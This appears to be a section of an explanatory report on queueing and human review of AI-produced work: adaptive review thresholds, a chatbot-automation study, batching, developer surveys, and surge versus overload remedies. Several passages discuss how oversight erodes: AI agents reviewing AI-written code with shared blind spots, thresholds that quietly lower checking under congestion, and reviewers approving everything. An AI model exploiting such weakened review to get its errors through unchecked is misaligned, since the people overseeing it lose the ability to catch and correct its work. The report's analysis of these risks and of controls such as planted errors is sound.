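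In Wang and Rachev's simulation, the best fixed threshold had a cost of 58.37, compared with 27.00 for one that responded only to the queue and 26.05 for one that also responded to the AI's reliability. These figures don't fit the model's stated inputs. The fixed threshold left an average of 0.22 cases in the human system, which implies that people saw fewer than 3% of cases, far from the best share. If the costs are per minute, as they seem to be, a fixed threshold of 0.3 should have a cost of only about 23. The simulation is therefore poor evidence of how much a moving threshold saves, and Wang and Rachev did not test one in a real service.

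*Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, July 2026) deals with an office that does not yet know how good its chatbot is. Requests of several types arrive one at a time. The office decides whether to pay for a chatbot attempt, and unresolved requests join a separate human queue for each type. One person serves all the queues. The chatbot attempts a request when

weight × estimated chance of success × number of that type waiting ≥ V

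Each type's weight reflects how harmful it is to leave that type of work unfinished, and a higher V makes the office more reluctant to pay for the chatbot. The person works on the type with the highest product of weight, queue length and estimated speed. Both estimates are set optimistically at first, so the office tries options it knows little about and learns from the results.

Montanari and colleagues prove that, over T requests, the method's total cost exceeds that of an office that knew everything from the start by an amount that grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the extra cost per request shrinks towards zero. The proof requires the person and the chatbot together to have some spare capacity. In simulations with five invented types of request, the method beat both always using the chatbot and never using it.

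A queue can be stable under this method and still be long. For 10,000 requests, the proof sets V at 100. The simulation's most common request type has a weight of 2.3 and a success rate of 82%, so with that V the chatbot would start only when about 53 requests of that type were waiting. This can happen because the method's objective includes chatbot use and the backlog left at the end, but not the time people spend waiting before then. An office that cares about waits would need to add waiting time to the objective.

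### Spending less human time on each draft

Better preparation can shorten the wait for a busy reviewer by more time than the preparation takes. Suppose the requester spends 3 minutes checking each draft, which saves the reviewer 1 minute. At 6 drafts an hour, the average wait for review falls from 32 minutes to 16. But if colleagues take turns requesting and reviewing, each draft takes 2 more minutes of their combined time, and their queue may get longer.

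In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers chose the two most helpful remedies among those they had used or seen. The most common choices were having the author check a change before submitting it (27% of respondents) and explaining the purpose of the change (26%). Assigning more people or hours to review and blocking oversized changes were each chosen by 11%. But far fewer developers had seen oversized changes blocked. About three in five of those who had seen this remedy chose it, compared with about one in three of those who had seen extra people or hours assigned. These figures reflect developers' opinions about what helped, not measured waiting times.

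Smaller batches help because work that arrives together has to wait for itself. If drafts reach the 80%-busy reviewer in groups of B, still averaging 6 an hour, the average wait is

W = 32 + 20 × (B − 1) minutes

Drafts released in groups of five wait an average of 112 minutes, and those released in groups of ten wait 212. Software that finishes drafts one at a time should therefore release each draft when it is finished.

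It is less clear whether dividing a large job into parts shortens the queue. If a reviewer spends 2 minutes of each 8-minute review getting oriented, splitting every draft into three adds 4 minutes of work per draft and raises the reviewer's utilisation from 0.8 to 1.2. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that one coding agent's changes were about eight times the median size of other groups' changes and waited longer for a first review. But that agent may also have received different tasks, so the study can't show that size caused the delay.

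Automating part of the review saves the most human time and carries the most risk. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that output can never exceed what people can read if they must read every line, and that the amount of checking should depend on the risk. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and proposes that a separate AI agent review all AI-written code, calling in a person only when its confidence is low or the risk is high. Neither paper measures how many more errors would get through. An AI reviewer may also overlook the same problems as the AI that wrote the code.

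In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of developers thought AI had made their reviews better, while 4% disagreed. But 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

Letting software approve some drafts shortens the review queue, but repairing the errors it misses can use up the time saved. Suppose 20% of drafts contain an error and the reviewer, who checks every draft, catches three-quarters of them. Software then approves the safer half, of which 6% contain errors, and the reviewer checks only the other half, of which 34% do. If reviews still average 8 minutes, the wait for review at 6 drafts an hour falls from 32 minutes to about 5, but the share of drafts with an uncaught error rises from 5% to 7.25%. The office saves an average of 4 minutes of review per draft, which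 is lost if the additional errors each take the reviewer more than about three hours to repair. Any harm to customers is a further loss.

### Surges and permanent overloads

Suppose 30 drafts are waiting after a busy morning. If 6 more arrive an hour and the reviewer can finish 7.5, clearing the backlog takes about 20 working hours. Borrowing a second reviewer cuts that to just over three. But if 8 drafts arrive an hour, one reviewer falls behind by half a draft every hour. Even if a second reviewer helps clear the backlog, it grows back to 30 drafts within 60 working hours once the first reviewer is working alone again.

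| Remedy | Temporary surge | Permanent overload |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on waiting drafts | Keeps drafts from going out of date | Moves the growing backlog to an earlier stage |
| Limit on submissions | Often too slow to introduce | Works if refused work does not return |
| More reviewers | Borrow trained people for a few days | Hire enough for the workload and a margin |
| Higher threshold for human review | Works at once and can be reversed | Becomes a lower standard of checking |
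| Better preparation or smaller batches | Helps if already in place | Works if it brings utilisation below one |
| Automated review of low-risk drafts | Risky if nobody has tested it | Works if repairs don't use up the time saved |

A threshold that rises with the queue needs particular care because it can lead an office to check less without anyone deciding that it should. The rule for skipping checks in *Queue & AI* also becomes more lenient under congestion. After a surge, the threshold falls as the queue shortens, but if the overload is permanent, it stays high and the office keeps checking less.

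*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting in advance a maximum review load per person for each level of risk. If the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation must slow the AI agents down, pause the least important ones or add reviewers. The paper also recommends tracking how many planted errors reviewers catch, because a team that keeps its queue short by approving everything would otherwise appear to be coping.
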